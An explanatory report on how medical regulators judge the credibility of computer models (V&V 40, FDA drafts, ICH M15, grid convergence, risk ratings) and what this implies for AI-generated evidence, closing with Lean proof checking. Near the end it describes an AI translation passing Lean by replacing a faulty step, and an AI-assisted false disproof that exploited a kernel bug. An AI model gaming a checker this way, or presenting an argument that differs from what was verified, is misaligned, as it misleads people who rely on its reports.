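# What medical regulators' acceptance of computer models teaches about trusting scientific evidence produced by AI

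## How computer models came to count as medical evidence, and what AI now adds

Medical regulators are public agencies that decide whether a company may sell a drug or medical device, and often whether it may first test the product on people. The company supplies the evidence, and the regulator uses it to judge whether the product is safe, effective and consistently made. Most of that evidence has always come from physical tests. Since about 2010, regulators, engineers and companies have worked out conditions under which a computer model's output may replace some of those tests. These conditions are a precedent for the newer problem of how far to trust a scientific claim that an AI system produced and that people cannot easily check.

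Medical evidence usually starts in the laboratory, where engineers flex a metal implant until it cracks or chemists expose cells to a compound. Animal studies follow, mainly to look for toxicity, and then clinical trials in people. This takes years and a great deal of money. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, suggest that simulation could save time and money, use fewer animals and make real trials smaller. A simulation can also give the same simulated patient both the treatment and the control, which no hospital can do.

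Some tests would be unethical to run on people. For example, a metal implant can absorb energy from an MRI scanner's radio waves and heat the tissue around it, but researchers can't burn patients to find out when the heating becomes dangerous. Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used implant heating as an example in the agency's webinar for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). Pathmanathan explained that researchers can test a computer model of this heating with a bench experiment, but hardly with clinical data.

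Simulated trials are also an obvious fit for rare and childhood diseases, where ordinary trials struggle to find enough participants, but few have been done so far. *In silico clinical trials in drug development* (Chen, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of the literature and a trial registry up to the end of 2023, which found 202 articles and 48 registered trials that involved simulated trials. Only 18 dealt with rare diseases and 4 with childhood diseases.

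American law has moved in the same direction. In the *FDA Modernization Act 2.0*, the U.S. Congress replaced the words "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" in a passage of the drug statute with "nonclinical tests." President Biden signed the act on December 29, 2022, and it authorizes computer models among other alternatives to animal testing, according to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *The FDA Modernization Act 2.0 Allows Animal Trials Alternatives*.

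### The organisations involved

The FDA regulates drugs and devices through separate centres, and its device centre wrote the agency's main guidance on simulation without a review by the drug centre. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. Regulators and drug-industry associations agree on common technical guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), partly so that companies need not repeat studies for each market. The ICH's six founding members were authorities and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan, according to the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), a notice in the US government's official journal.

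The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society that writes engineering standards, published a standard for models of medical devices that supplied much of the vocabulary regulators now share.

FDA guidance sets out the agency's current thinking but does not bind companies, which may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

### The vocabulary, with a cup of coffee

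Take a cup of coffee at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C. Will it be cool enough to drink in ten minutes? A physicist would start from Newton's law of cooling, by which the coffee loses heat in proportion to the gap between its own temperature and the room's:

dT/dt = −k(T − 20)

Here T is the coffee's temperature, t is the time in minutes and k is a constant for the cup, say 0.03 per minute. This is a first-principles model, one built on equations for known physics, chemistry or physiology. A café owner could instead log the temperatures of a thousand cups and fit a machine-learning model to them. That would be a data-driven model, which relies on a fit to data instead of a governing equation.

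A computer typically solves the physicist's equation in small time steps, which introduce an error. With a simple method and five-minute steps, the answer after ten minutes is 70.6 °C. With one-minute steps it is 71.6 °C, and the exact solution is 71.9 °C. Verification means looking for errors of this sort and for mistakes in the code, which requires no measurements of real coffee. Validation means comparing the model's answer with a real cup. After ten minutes, a thermometer in that cup might read 66 °C because the equation, with this value of k, doesn't account for all the heat lost to evaporation. The model would then be wrong about the coffee even though the computer had solved the equation correctly. The FDA webinar makes the same distinction, describing verification as a question of mathematics and software and validation as one that needs observations of the real world.

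The café's model has no physical equation to check the code against, so verification can only confirm that the software fitted and calculated as intended. Nearly all the trust has to come from testing the model on cups that weren't used to fit it. It may do very well on those and still fail on an insulated mug. Chen and colleagues warn that in medicine, too, models based on machine learning depend heavily on their training data and need not reflect the real mechanism, so using them beyond that data calls for extra caution.

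The mug is a problem of applicability, meaning how far validation in the tested conditions supports using the model in the conditions that matter. Uncertainty quantification addresses a different problem, which is that nobody knows k exactly. If k is between 0.025 and 0.035, the exact solution after ten minutes is between 69.3 and 74.5 °C, and the prediction should be reported as that range.

Most real models fall between these extremes. Even the physicist's k probably came from measurements, and medical models often combine physical equations with parts fitted to data.

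Regulators also use a few terms to describe the decision that a model informs. The question of interest is the real-world question or decision that the model's output is meant to help answer, here whether the coffee will be drinkable. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering it, including what other evidence counts, such as a small sip. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be, and how likely, if the decision is wrong. An adult might burn their tongue on the coffee, but a baby given milk that is too hot could be hurt much more seriously. Influence and consequence together make up the model risk, which determines how much checking the model needs.

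Credibility is trust in a model's output for one stated use, based on evidence collected for that use. The café's model might therefore be credible for coffee but not for the baby's milk.

Pathmanathan and colleagues call a patient model a "virtual patient" when its parameters are set, either from a real person's data or by sampling from a distribution. An in-silico trial is a computational study that tests a medical intervention on a group of virtual patients.

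### From a device standard to a drug guideline

ASME set up its committee on device models in 2010, as Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) recount in *In silico trials*. An American public-private consortium began promoting simulation in 2012, and a European project with more than 600 experts followed in 2013. By 2016 both the US Congress and the European Parliament had urged their regulators to include simulation in the regulatory process.

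The committee's standard, V&V 40 (for "verification and validation"), came out in 2018. Its central idea is that the amount of checking should match how much depends on the model. It contains no formula for a final score. Brent Craven, an FDA science adviser on the panel of the FDA webinar, said the judgement often comes down to a somewhat subjective justification. The standard therefore offers no pass mark that could be applied to AI.

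In November 2023 the device centre built on the standard with the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). V&V 40 had tacitly assumed that a company would validate its model with well-controlled bench experiments. The guidance also accepts other support, including comparisons with animal data, clinical data and whole populations, and sorts it into eight categories. Much work remained, and the FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* lists among the gaps that many established or proposed models have never been rigorously evaluated. But the guidance covers only first-principles models and the first-principles parts of mixed ones, so it excludes machine learning on its own.

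The FDA's drug centre had less choice about AI, because companies were already including it in their submissions. The centre had experience with over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft takes the question of interest, the context of use and model risk from V&V 40, and a footnote acknowledges that ASME developed that standard specifically for physics-based models. So the FDA has already extended at least the standard's opening steps from physics-based models to trained ones. The document was still a draft in mid-2026.

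ICH then put both families of model under one framework for drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) lists machine learning alongside models of physiology and disease progression, and cites V&V 40 as the source of some of its concepts. ICH's regulatory members adopted M15 on January 29, 2026, according to the guideline, though the FDA notice dates their endorsement to February. The FDA issued M15 as American guidance with that notice on June 3, and it took effect in the European Union on July 23.

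Under Executive Order 14434, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" (SI) where it used to write AI, and both terms appear on its pages during the transition.

The FDA, like the companies it regulates, now uses AI. Its staff have a language model called Elsa for support tasks such as writing and summarizing reports, and the agency has announced plans for AI agents to support premarket product reviews, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*. The commissioner who pushed for this and the chief AI officer have since left, so the pace is uncertain. If the plans go ahead, an AI system may help assess evidence that another AI system helped produce.

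### Three kinds of AI-generated evidence

AI-generated scientific evidence is a prediction, analysis or conclusion produced by an AI system and offered as a reason to believe a scientific claim. The term covers very different kinds of work, and what a person can still inspect depends on the kind.

The most familiar kind of AI evidence is a trained model's prediction. For instance, software takes in a trial participant's laboratory values and returns the risk of a dangerous reaction to the drug. A reviewer can examine the model's training data, its design and its record on cases outside that data, but no one can follow the calculation from input to output as an argument, because it runs through so many fitted numbers. The FDA draft acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how such models arrive at their conclusions, and asks companies to describe their methods openly. Repetition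 partly makes up for this difficulty, since a trained model gives the same kind of answer thousands of times, and anyone who has the true answers for enough comparable cases can estimate how often it is wrong.

An AI system can also write and run a conventional analysis or simulation. If a coding assistant had written the program for the cooling coffee, a sceptic could inspect the equation, code, data and output, and could rerun the program or write a second version. Under the M15 text published by the European Medicines Agency, companies should already submit the data and scripts behind their evidence or keep them available for review. The checks M15 describes do not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

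Readers may still not know which analyses the AI tried and dropped, or why it chose the one it reported. A log would help with the first problem. People outside a regulator's office also can't assume they will have access to the code. Of the 76 articles on specific drugs that Chen and colleagues examined closely, only 18 came with an open-source implementation.

The hardest case is a conclusion or argument that an AI agent reached by itself. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a literature search or a programming environment. Suppose a company asks an agent whether a compound is likely to damage the liver. The agent selects some studies, leaves out others, runs a few calculations and returns ten pages arguing that the risk is small. An expert can read the pages, look up every citation, repeat every calculation and go through the log of the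 agent's actions if the company kept it. These checks are worth doing, though they take time. But the written argument may not match the process that led to the conclusion, and it won't show which studies the agent never looked for. A single argument also has no error rate, and the nearest substitute is the agent's record on other questions to which experts know the answer.

The regulators' documents fit this last case poorly. M15 counts conclusions drawn from a model's results among its "model outcomes", so it would plausibly cover an agent's interpretation of a simulation. It probably would not cover an argument assembled from published studies, because there is no model to evaluate. The FDA draft defines AI broadly enough to include an agent, but it excludes drug discovery, where a research agent would do much of its work. The details it requests, such as architecture and training data,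 also describe a trained model rather than an argument.

One project can easily contain all of these kinds of evidence. An AI agent may train a model, write the code to apply it and then produce an argument based on the result. Anyone vetting the project has to separate them before choosing how to check each one, and has to know which of the regulators' practices work for which kind of evidence.

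## Stating what the model is for and how much depends on it

Before anyone checks a model's code or compares its output with measurements, the company has to write down which decision the model will inform and how much will depend on it. The FDA's draft on AI in drug submissions sets out seven steps. The first three are to define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess the model risk. The other four cover the checks, from planning them to judging whether they were enough. The agency illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs.

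### Writing the question and the context of use

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation in a clinic for 24 hours after dosing. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. For the next trial, the company wants to use an AI model to identify such participants so that they can go home after their dose. The question of interest is which participants are at low enough risk to skip inpatient monitoring.

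That question specifies a decision that someone will make. A vaguer question, such as whether the model is good at predicting reactions, would be useless for the later steps because nobody could say what harm a wrong answer would cause.

The FDA divides the context of use into the model's role and its scope. For Drug A, the role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. The scope is how far the decision about who goes home depends on the model. Here it depends entirely on the model, with no doctor's assessment or further test taken into account, and the company has to state this in the context of use.

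Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in multidose vials. An AI system examines images of every vial to find any with the wrong fill level, and the question of interest is "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?" The company also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing it, and the context of use also records that the AI system is therefore not the only check on fill volume before the drug reaches patients.

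### From two ratings to one

The company next rates model influence and decision consequence independently. In a footnote, the FDA says companies should judge the consequence from the question of interest alone, regardless of how they will use the model.

The footnote prevents a company from counting one safeguard twice. Drug B's sample measurements already lower the model's influence, so the company can't also use them to lower the consequence rating by arguing that they make harm less likely.

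For Drug A, the FDA expects both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision to be high, so the model risk is high. The model's output alone determines who goes home, and a participant wrongly placed in the low-risk group could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment. For Drug B, the consequence is also high, because a wrongly filled vial can lead to medication errors, for example when a nurse can't withdraw the labelled amount. But the sample measurements reduce the model's influence to low, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

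Neither result depends on how accurate the model is. The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm, "and not risk intrinsic to the model." An accurate model and an inaccurate one would get the same rating if a company put them to the same use. The rating determines how much evidence of accuracy the company must produce, so it would make little sense to base the rating on accuracy that the company hasn't yet shown.

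So a company can also lower the risk without changing the model. If a physician assessed each Drug A participant using separate tests, without seeing the model's output, and participants went home only when both assessments showed low risk, the model would have less influence on the decision. The consequence of a wrong decision would still be high, but the overall risk would probably drop to medium. If every participant stayed in the clinic and nurses used the model only as a guide to whom to check first, a wrong decision would be less dangerous, and the consequence rating would fall as well.

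Deciding how much the extra evidence should lower the rating is harder than the Drug B example suggests. Suppose one vial in a thousand is underfilled and the company measures 20 vials per batch. The sample then has about a 2% chance of including an underfilled vial. The measurements would quickly expose a filling machine that underfilled every vial, but they would usually miss scattered faults, so catching those depends almost entirely on the AI system. I would call the system's influence low for the first problem and high for the second.

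The FDA may ask for minimal information about certain low-risk models and their data. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria. The agency strongly encourages companies to discuss a model's risk rating and their proposed checks with it early.

### What the international guideline adds

The M15 guideline, as published by the European Medicines Agency, follows the same steps but calls decision consequence the "consequence of wrong decision". A company enters its answers in a standard assessment table, rates each element low, medium or high, and must justify every rating in writing. The guideline recommends a separate table for each question of interest.

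Under M15, a model's output should generally count as having high influence when it is the only support for a decision. ICH added this rule after the 2024 draft, according to *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026). It also added an instruction to consider both the severity and the likelihood of harm.

M15 gives companies more freedom in combining the ratings. Two low ratings generally make the overall risk low, and two high ratings make it high. When the ratings differ, the overall risk may follow whichever one matters more in that case, but the company has to explain its choice. A maker of Drug B could follow the FDA and rate the overall risk medium, or it could reasonably argue that the danger to patients matters most and rate it high.

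The main addition is model impact, which is how far the proposed approach departs from what regulators would normally require to answer the question, or from what they would expect if no formal standard exists. European regulators already used a similar idea, called "regulatory impact". In *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models*, Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues (2021) describe regulatory impact as low when modelling is only descriptive and the key data come from elsewhere, and high when modelling replaces data that a clinical trial would traditionally have supplied. They considered the concept broader than model influence because it includes a comparison with current standards of evidence.

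M15 separates a model's impact from its influence and leaves impact out of the model risk. This is useful because impact can be high when influence is low. A company might want to drop a customary study that rarely changes anyone's mind, and use a model to fill the small gap. The model risk could be low because the decision would rest mostly on other evidence and an error would do little harm. The impact could still be high because the company is asking to skip something regulators normally expect, so it would be wise to raise the matter with them early.

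### A completed assessment table

ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026), part of the official M15 training material, contains a table filled in for an imaginary drug. Adults with a chronic disease receive 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight by infusion every four weeks. The company wants the label to allow a fixed dose as well, which would be more practical and might prevent arithmetic errors. Regulators would typically require a clinical study before accepting the new regimen.

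The company instead offers a population pharmacokinetic model, which is a statistical model of how the level of a drug in the blood changes over time and varies between patients. The company fitted it to data from its earlier trials, all of which used weight-based doses, and found that body weight was the only patient characteristic that made a significant difference.

The example doesn't specify the fixed dose, but 280 mg would be a natural choice because it equals 4 mg/kg for a 70 kg person. A 50 kg patient would then receive 5.6 mg/kg and a 120 kg patient only 2.3 mg/kg. The company has to show that this dose is neither too high for the lighter patient nor too low for the heavier one.

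The question of interest is whether a fixed dose would be about as safe and effective as the approved one. The model predicts only blood levels, and the trials link those levels to benefit and harm, which explains the first rating in the table.

| Element | Rating | Justification, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Medium | The simulations and the clinical data both contribute significantly |
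| Consequence of wrong decision | Medium | Low for loss of efficacy, medium for safety |
| Model risk | Medium | Influence and consequence are both medium |
| Model impact | High | The standard is a clinical study, and the company proposes to do without one |

The consequence rating took the most work. On efficacy, 95% of patients in an earlier trial had stayed within the effective range at half the exposure reached in the final trials, and changing to fixed dosing was unlikely to reduce exposure by more than that. On safety, patients had received up to twice the final exposure without serious adverse events. Mild infusion reactions such as fever and chills affected 10% of patients at 8 mg/kg and 5% at 4 mg/kg. But data at these exposures were limited, so the company could not exclude a rare serious harm. It rated the safety consequence medium and used that as the overall rating because it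 was the worse of the two.

The model risk affects how strict the acceptance criteria must be. The table sets limits on how far the simulated blood levels may fall outside the ranges reached in the final trials, and ICH notes that a high-risk case would need tighter limits. ICH wrote the limits as letters instead of numbers to avoid setting a precedent for other drugs. It also warns that the ratings are only illustrative, so another company can follow the same kind of reasoning but can't look up how much evidence a medium rating requires.

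### Rating an AI agent's conclusion

These steps should work well for AI-generated evidence because they don't require knowing how the model works. Suppose the company is deciding whether to start giving the compound to volunteers, and it has results from cell experiments and an animal study as well as the agent's ten-page argument that the compound poses little risk to the liver. The agent's influence on the decision might then be low or medium, but the consequence of a wrong decision is high because liver damage can kill.

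If the company wanted to skip the animal study because of the agent's argument, both influence and impact would rise, even though the ten pages would be the same. If chemists used those pages only to choose which of five compounds to make first, a mistake would waste some time and materials. Someone who knew the project could work out these ratings without opening the agent's log.

This matters for people who have to vet work outside their own speciality. Musuamba and colleagues observe that modellers can overwhelm experts in other fields with technical details, and argue that an explicit procedure leads to a better-informed discussion. An AI agent can produce such detail much faster than any modeller, so a reader has even more reason to start with the decision.

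The influence rating needs more care here than for Drug B, where the sample measurements don't depend on the AI system. An agent may have summarised the animal study for the company, or chosen which cell experiments to include in the file. One misreading by the agent could then distort several pieces of evidence that look separate. In that case they should count as a single source, and by M15's rule the agent's influence would be high. A toxicologist's approval also adds little if they have read only the agent's report.

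The context of use is harder to write for an agent, because an agent will accept almost any question. Drug A's model takes in a fixed set of values and returns a risk group, so its use has clear limits. The FDA's device centre faces a related problem with medical devices built on generative AI, and published a discussion paper about them in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that such devices can accept open-ended inputs and perform many subtasks. A conversation may begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. As MedTech Dive reported, this can make the boundaries of a device's intended use harder to know.

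These devices serve patients and clinicians and don't produce evidence for drug submissions, but in either setting, an agent that can be asked anything has no single context of use. The best workaround is probably to rate each conclusion instead of the agent. For example, "This report will help decide whether to start the first trial, alongside the animal study" is a good context of use. But somebody has to write one for every conclusion that matters, and an agent can produce conclusions faster than people can rate them.

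A conclusion carefully rated for one decision can later be used to support another that nobody rated. Applying the pharmacokinetic model to a new dose means running it again, which gives the company an occasion to ask whether the new use is riskier. A sentence such as "the risk to the liver is small" can be reused without rerunning anything, so that question may not come up. The chemists' low-stakes summary might end up in a trial plan, or in material that another agent reads, without the note that it was only meant for choosing compounds. M15 allows for new questions that emerge during development and may need their own tables, but this helps only if someone notices that the question has changed.

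### When reviewers disagree

The FDA acknowledges in its draft that assessing model risk takes expertise and judgement from both companies and the agency. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about the liver report. One might rate its influence low because the company also has an animal study. The other might consider animal studies a poor guide to liver damage in people and rate it high. If the consequence is high, the FDA's matrix would put the model risk at medium under the first reviewer's rating and high under the second's.

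The FDA has received similar complaints about the risk grid in its discussion paper on generative AI devices. The grid combines how independently a device acts with how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the grid as conceptually similar to the matrix for drugs.

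The resemblance is limited because independence of action is different from model influence. Software that only reports a patient's risk of future heart trouble is in the grid's lowest category of activity, according to MedTech Dive. But if a doctor had no other evidence, that risk score would have high influence under the drug draft.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but argues that the FDA has given no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. Manufacturers may describe similar devices differently, and FDA reviewers may lack a common standard for judging them. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in description could move a device into a category with a much heavier regulatory burden. Companies would then have a reason to design around the category lines instead of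 the actual risk. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine.

The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and AI developers, who would bear the cost of strict ratings. But its objections are sound, and they apply equally to the three-level ratings for drugs. M15 does not define the point at which low influence becomes medium.

The discussion paper partly addresses the worry about category lines. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA recognises in the paper that the difference between informing people and directing them may be a continuum. Covington points out that the agency hasn't specified how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, so it is unclear whether the burden would jump. The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026, the date of the Chamber's letter.

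For drugs, ICH has at least supplied a worked example and made written justifications compulsory. A justification would show the two reviewers of the liver report that they disagree about the value of the animal study, so they could discuss it, even though it wouldn't force them to agree. It also gives the regulator something specific to challenge, which matters because the company fills in the table itself and a lower rating means less work. A research group that relies on its own agent's conclusion has the same incentive and usually no regulator to object, so it should have someone outside the project review the rating.

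## Verification: checking that the computation was done correctly

Once a company has rated the model risk, it can check the model, starting with the computation. Viceconti and colleagues advise modellers to make the numerical errors too small to affect the results before comparing the model with real measurements. Otherwise an error in the program could cancel out an error in the physics, and a poor model would appear to match reality.

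Verification has two parts. Code verification checks the program for mistakes. Calculation verification estimates how far the program's answer to a particular problem is from the exact solution of the equations.

### Finding mistakes in the code

A simulated trial usually combines several smaller models, such as a model of the patient, a model of the device and a statistical formula that turns a mechanical stress into a chance of complications. Pathmanathan and colleagues want unit tests for all of them, and for the routine that samples the virtual patients. A unit test runs one piece of a program on inputs for which the programmer already knows the right output.

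A more demanding test uses a whole problem with a known exact solution, such as the cooling coffee. The exact temperature after ten minutes is 71.86 °C. A simple program that uses one-minute steps gives an answer 0.24 °C too low. With half-minute steps, the answer is 0.12 °C too low. Halving the step halves the error, so the observed order of convergence is 1, which matches the theoretical order for this method. Viceconti and colleagues consider this comparison the most stringent form of code verification.

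Suppose the programmer had typed 22 °C for the room temperature instead of 20 °C. The answer would then be 0.29 °C too high with one-minute steps and 0.40 °C too high with half-minute steps, and the error would approach 0.52 °C as the steps became smaller. An error that grows as the steps shrink means that something in the code is wrong. But a person who saw only the answers, 72.14 °C and then 72.26 °C, would have no reason to be suspicious, because they would seem to be converging. This is why the code needs testing on a problem with a known answer before anyone relies on it for a problem without one.

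Few medical problems have exact solutions, so modellers also compare their program with one that has already passed such tests. Several groups can also solve the same precisely specified problem independently and compare their results. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that such exercises have been useful in various fields, and propose a "grand challenge" in which several groups would run the same simulated trial. If the groups disagree, at least one has made a mistake or read the problem differently. Agreement is weaker evidence, since they may all have used the same faulty software library.

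### Estimating the numerical error

A simulation of blood flow divides space into small cells, and the answer depends on their size. Suppose a company simulates the pressure drop across an artificial heart valve, then repeats the simulation twice, halving the width of the cells each time.

| Grid | Spacing | Pressure drop (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | h | f₃ = 11.6 |
| Medium | h/2 | f₂ = 10.4 |
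| Fine | h/4 | f₁ = 10.1 |

The company doesn't know the exact solution, but it can estimate it by assuming that the error is proportional to some power p of the spacing. The changes between grids then reveal p, the observed order. With r as the refinement ratio, here 2:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r = ln(1.2 / 0.3) / ln 2 = 2

At order 2, each halving of the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. The company can therefore extrapolate to a grid with infinitely small cells:

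f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (r^p − 1) = 10.1 − 0.3 / 3 = 10.0

Measured against that value, the errors on the three grids are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Engineers usually report the remaining uncertainty as a grid convergence index, which the engineer Patrick Roache devised:

GCI = 1.25 × |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (r^p − 1) = 1.25 × 0.0297 / 3 ≈ 1.2%

The 1.25 is a customary safety factor for a study with three grids. The index gives a range of about 9.98 to 10.22 mmHg for the exact solution of the equations.

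The formulas work only if the grids are already fine enough for the error to shrink at a predictable rate as they are refined. If the company's method had a theoretical order of 2 but the three outputs gave an order of 0.7, the company would have to refine the grids further before trusting the extrapolation.

Whether 1.2% is small enough depends on the decision. If the valve has to stay below 15 mmHg, the numerical error hardly matters. If the limit is 10.2 mmHg, the company can't yet tell whether the exact solution meets it.

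Some medical models have no spatial grid or governing equations. Russo, Parasiliti Palumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Model verification tools*, deal with agent-based models, which follow individual cells or molecules as they interact according to rules. (The name is a coincidence, and these models have nothing to do with AI agents.) Their software reruns a model with the same random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and checks that the results are identical. It also repeats the simulation with different time steps and calculates the percentage error:

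e = 100 × (q* − q) / q*

Here q* might be the peak number of infected cells with the smallest practical time step, and q the same quantity with a longer step. The model passes if the error is below 5%, a limit that Russo and colleagues took from earlier work. The method is easy to apply, but the reference run also has some error, and the limit stays the same however much depends on the answer. The software also varies the inputs to find any for which a tiny change makes the output jump.

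### One patient is not a whole cohort

Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that modellers commonly do calculation verification on only one virtual patient, whom they assume to be representative. They refine the grid for that patient, then use the same spacing for everyone. The error might be under 1% for that patient but much larger for another. In the valve example, a patient with an unusually narrow outflow could have a fast jet of blood that is too thin for the grid to resolve.

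One suggestion is to check two random subsets of the virtual patients to see whether the errors are consistent. Another is to use one random subset to calculate a confidence interval for the error, then carry that interval through the analysis. If computing time is short, modellers can concentrate on the patients they expect to be the worst cases.

A small random sample could easily miss a rare problem. If the grid is too coarse for 1% of the virtual patients, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. A few patients may matter most for a question about safety, so it would be sensible to add the expected worst cases to the random sample.

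People can also introduce errors. Some models need a person to trace the outline of an organ on a scan, and two people may trace it differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues say modellers should confirm that such choices don't affect the outputs.

### When an AI system wrote the program

All of these checks apply equally to a program written by an AI system. If an AI agent chose the time step, the statistical method or the rule for excluding outliers, reviewers can also use the check applied to people who trace scans, by having the agent repeat the analysis several times from the same instructions and seeing how much the result varies.

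AI also makes some verification faster. Persuading a second research group to rebuild a simulation might take months, but a second AI system may write an independent version in a day. Comparing the two versions is more informative if different models wrote them, because two copies of one model are likely to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

The tests also need an independent source. Suppose an AI system mistakes a drug's clearance in millilitres per minute for litres per hour, then writes both the program and its unit tests. The program will pass every test. A reviewer who ran the program on one worked example from a pharmacology textbook would find the mistake.

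### What can be verified in a neural network

A trained neural network leaves much less to verify because, like the café's model, it has no governing equation. Its developers can still test the software around it, and they have good reason to, because ordinary mistakes there can be serious. For example, laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre, and the second number is about 88 times the first. If the software that selects low-risk participants for Drug A confused the two units, the network would do its calculations correctly but with the wrong creatinine values.

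Developers can also run the same-seed and small-change tests of Russo and colleagues on a network, but the results may be hard to interpret. If a participant's predicted risk doubles after a tiny change in one laboratory value, the network may have learned a spurious pattern or a real threshold, and developers can tell which only by using data from patients.

A network that imitates another model is an exception. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe emulators, which learn from many runs of a slow simulation and then serve as a fast substitute for it. A developer can compare an emulator with the full simulation on as many new cases as computing time allows. This tests only how well the emulator reproduces the simulation, so the simulation still needs its own verification.

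### How a proof assistant checks an argument

A mathematical argument can undergo a stricter check than any medical simulation does. People or AI systems write the proof in a formal language, using a program called a proof assistant, and a computer confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In Lean, one such program, a component called the kernel does the checking. It either accepts or rejects the whole proof, whereas a grid study produces an estimate of the error.

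The length of the proof hardly matters. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof, in Lean code, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, according to its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

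They worked through four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims of this kind. The first was whether the formal statement means what it should. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted carefully. The second was whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third was whether the code proves that exact statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it does. The fourth was whether the proof is valid, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

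A proof also rests on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Someone writing a proof dishonestly or carelessly could add whatever it needs as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A computer can automatically list the axioms a proof uses.

So nobody had to read 17 million lines. People had to judge the statement, and computers did the rest.

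### Mistakes that get past the computer

A theorem's formal statement can be easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles this version without an error. It would reject any attempted proof, so the mistake would eventually be found. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

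Some statements also take far more reading to check than others. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the statement, most of them in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. It is odd to rely on a formal proof as evidence that its own statement is right, but the evidence is reasonable, since a random slip in the definitions would probably make the theorem false and unprovable.

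Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, calls the backlog of definitions that no expert has reviewed "semantic debt". Further work builds on these definitions, and the library still compiles, but its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on. Guu sees no technical solution and argues that trust must again depend on the judgement of maintainers and expert communities.

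A reader may also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. Last October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In the code for a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena has no reason to think the papers are wrong.

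Even when the theorem is the same, the written proof may differ from the one Lean checked. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a sound one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no general procedure can guarantee faithful translation. An expert can still compare a particular translation with its original, because the result concerns procedures that must work for all possible texts. But anyone who cites the written argument should know that Lean may have checked a different one.

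The checker itself can be wrong, though this is the easiest problem to fix. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about simple number sequences. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, and an unrelated bug let it pass a slightly outdated version of an independent checker (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

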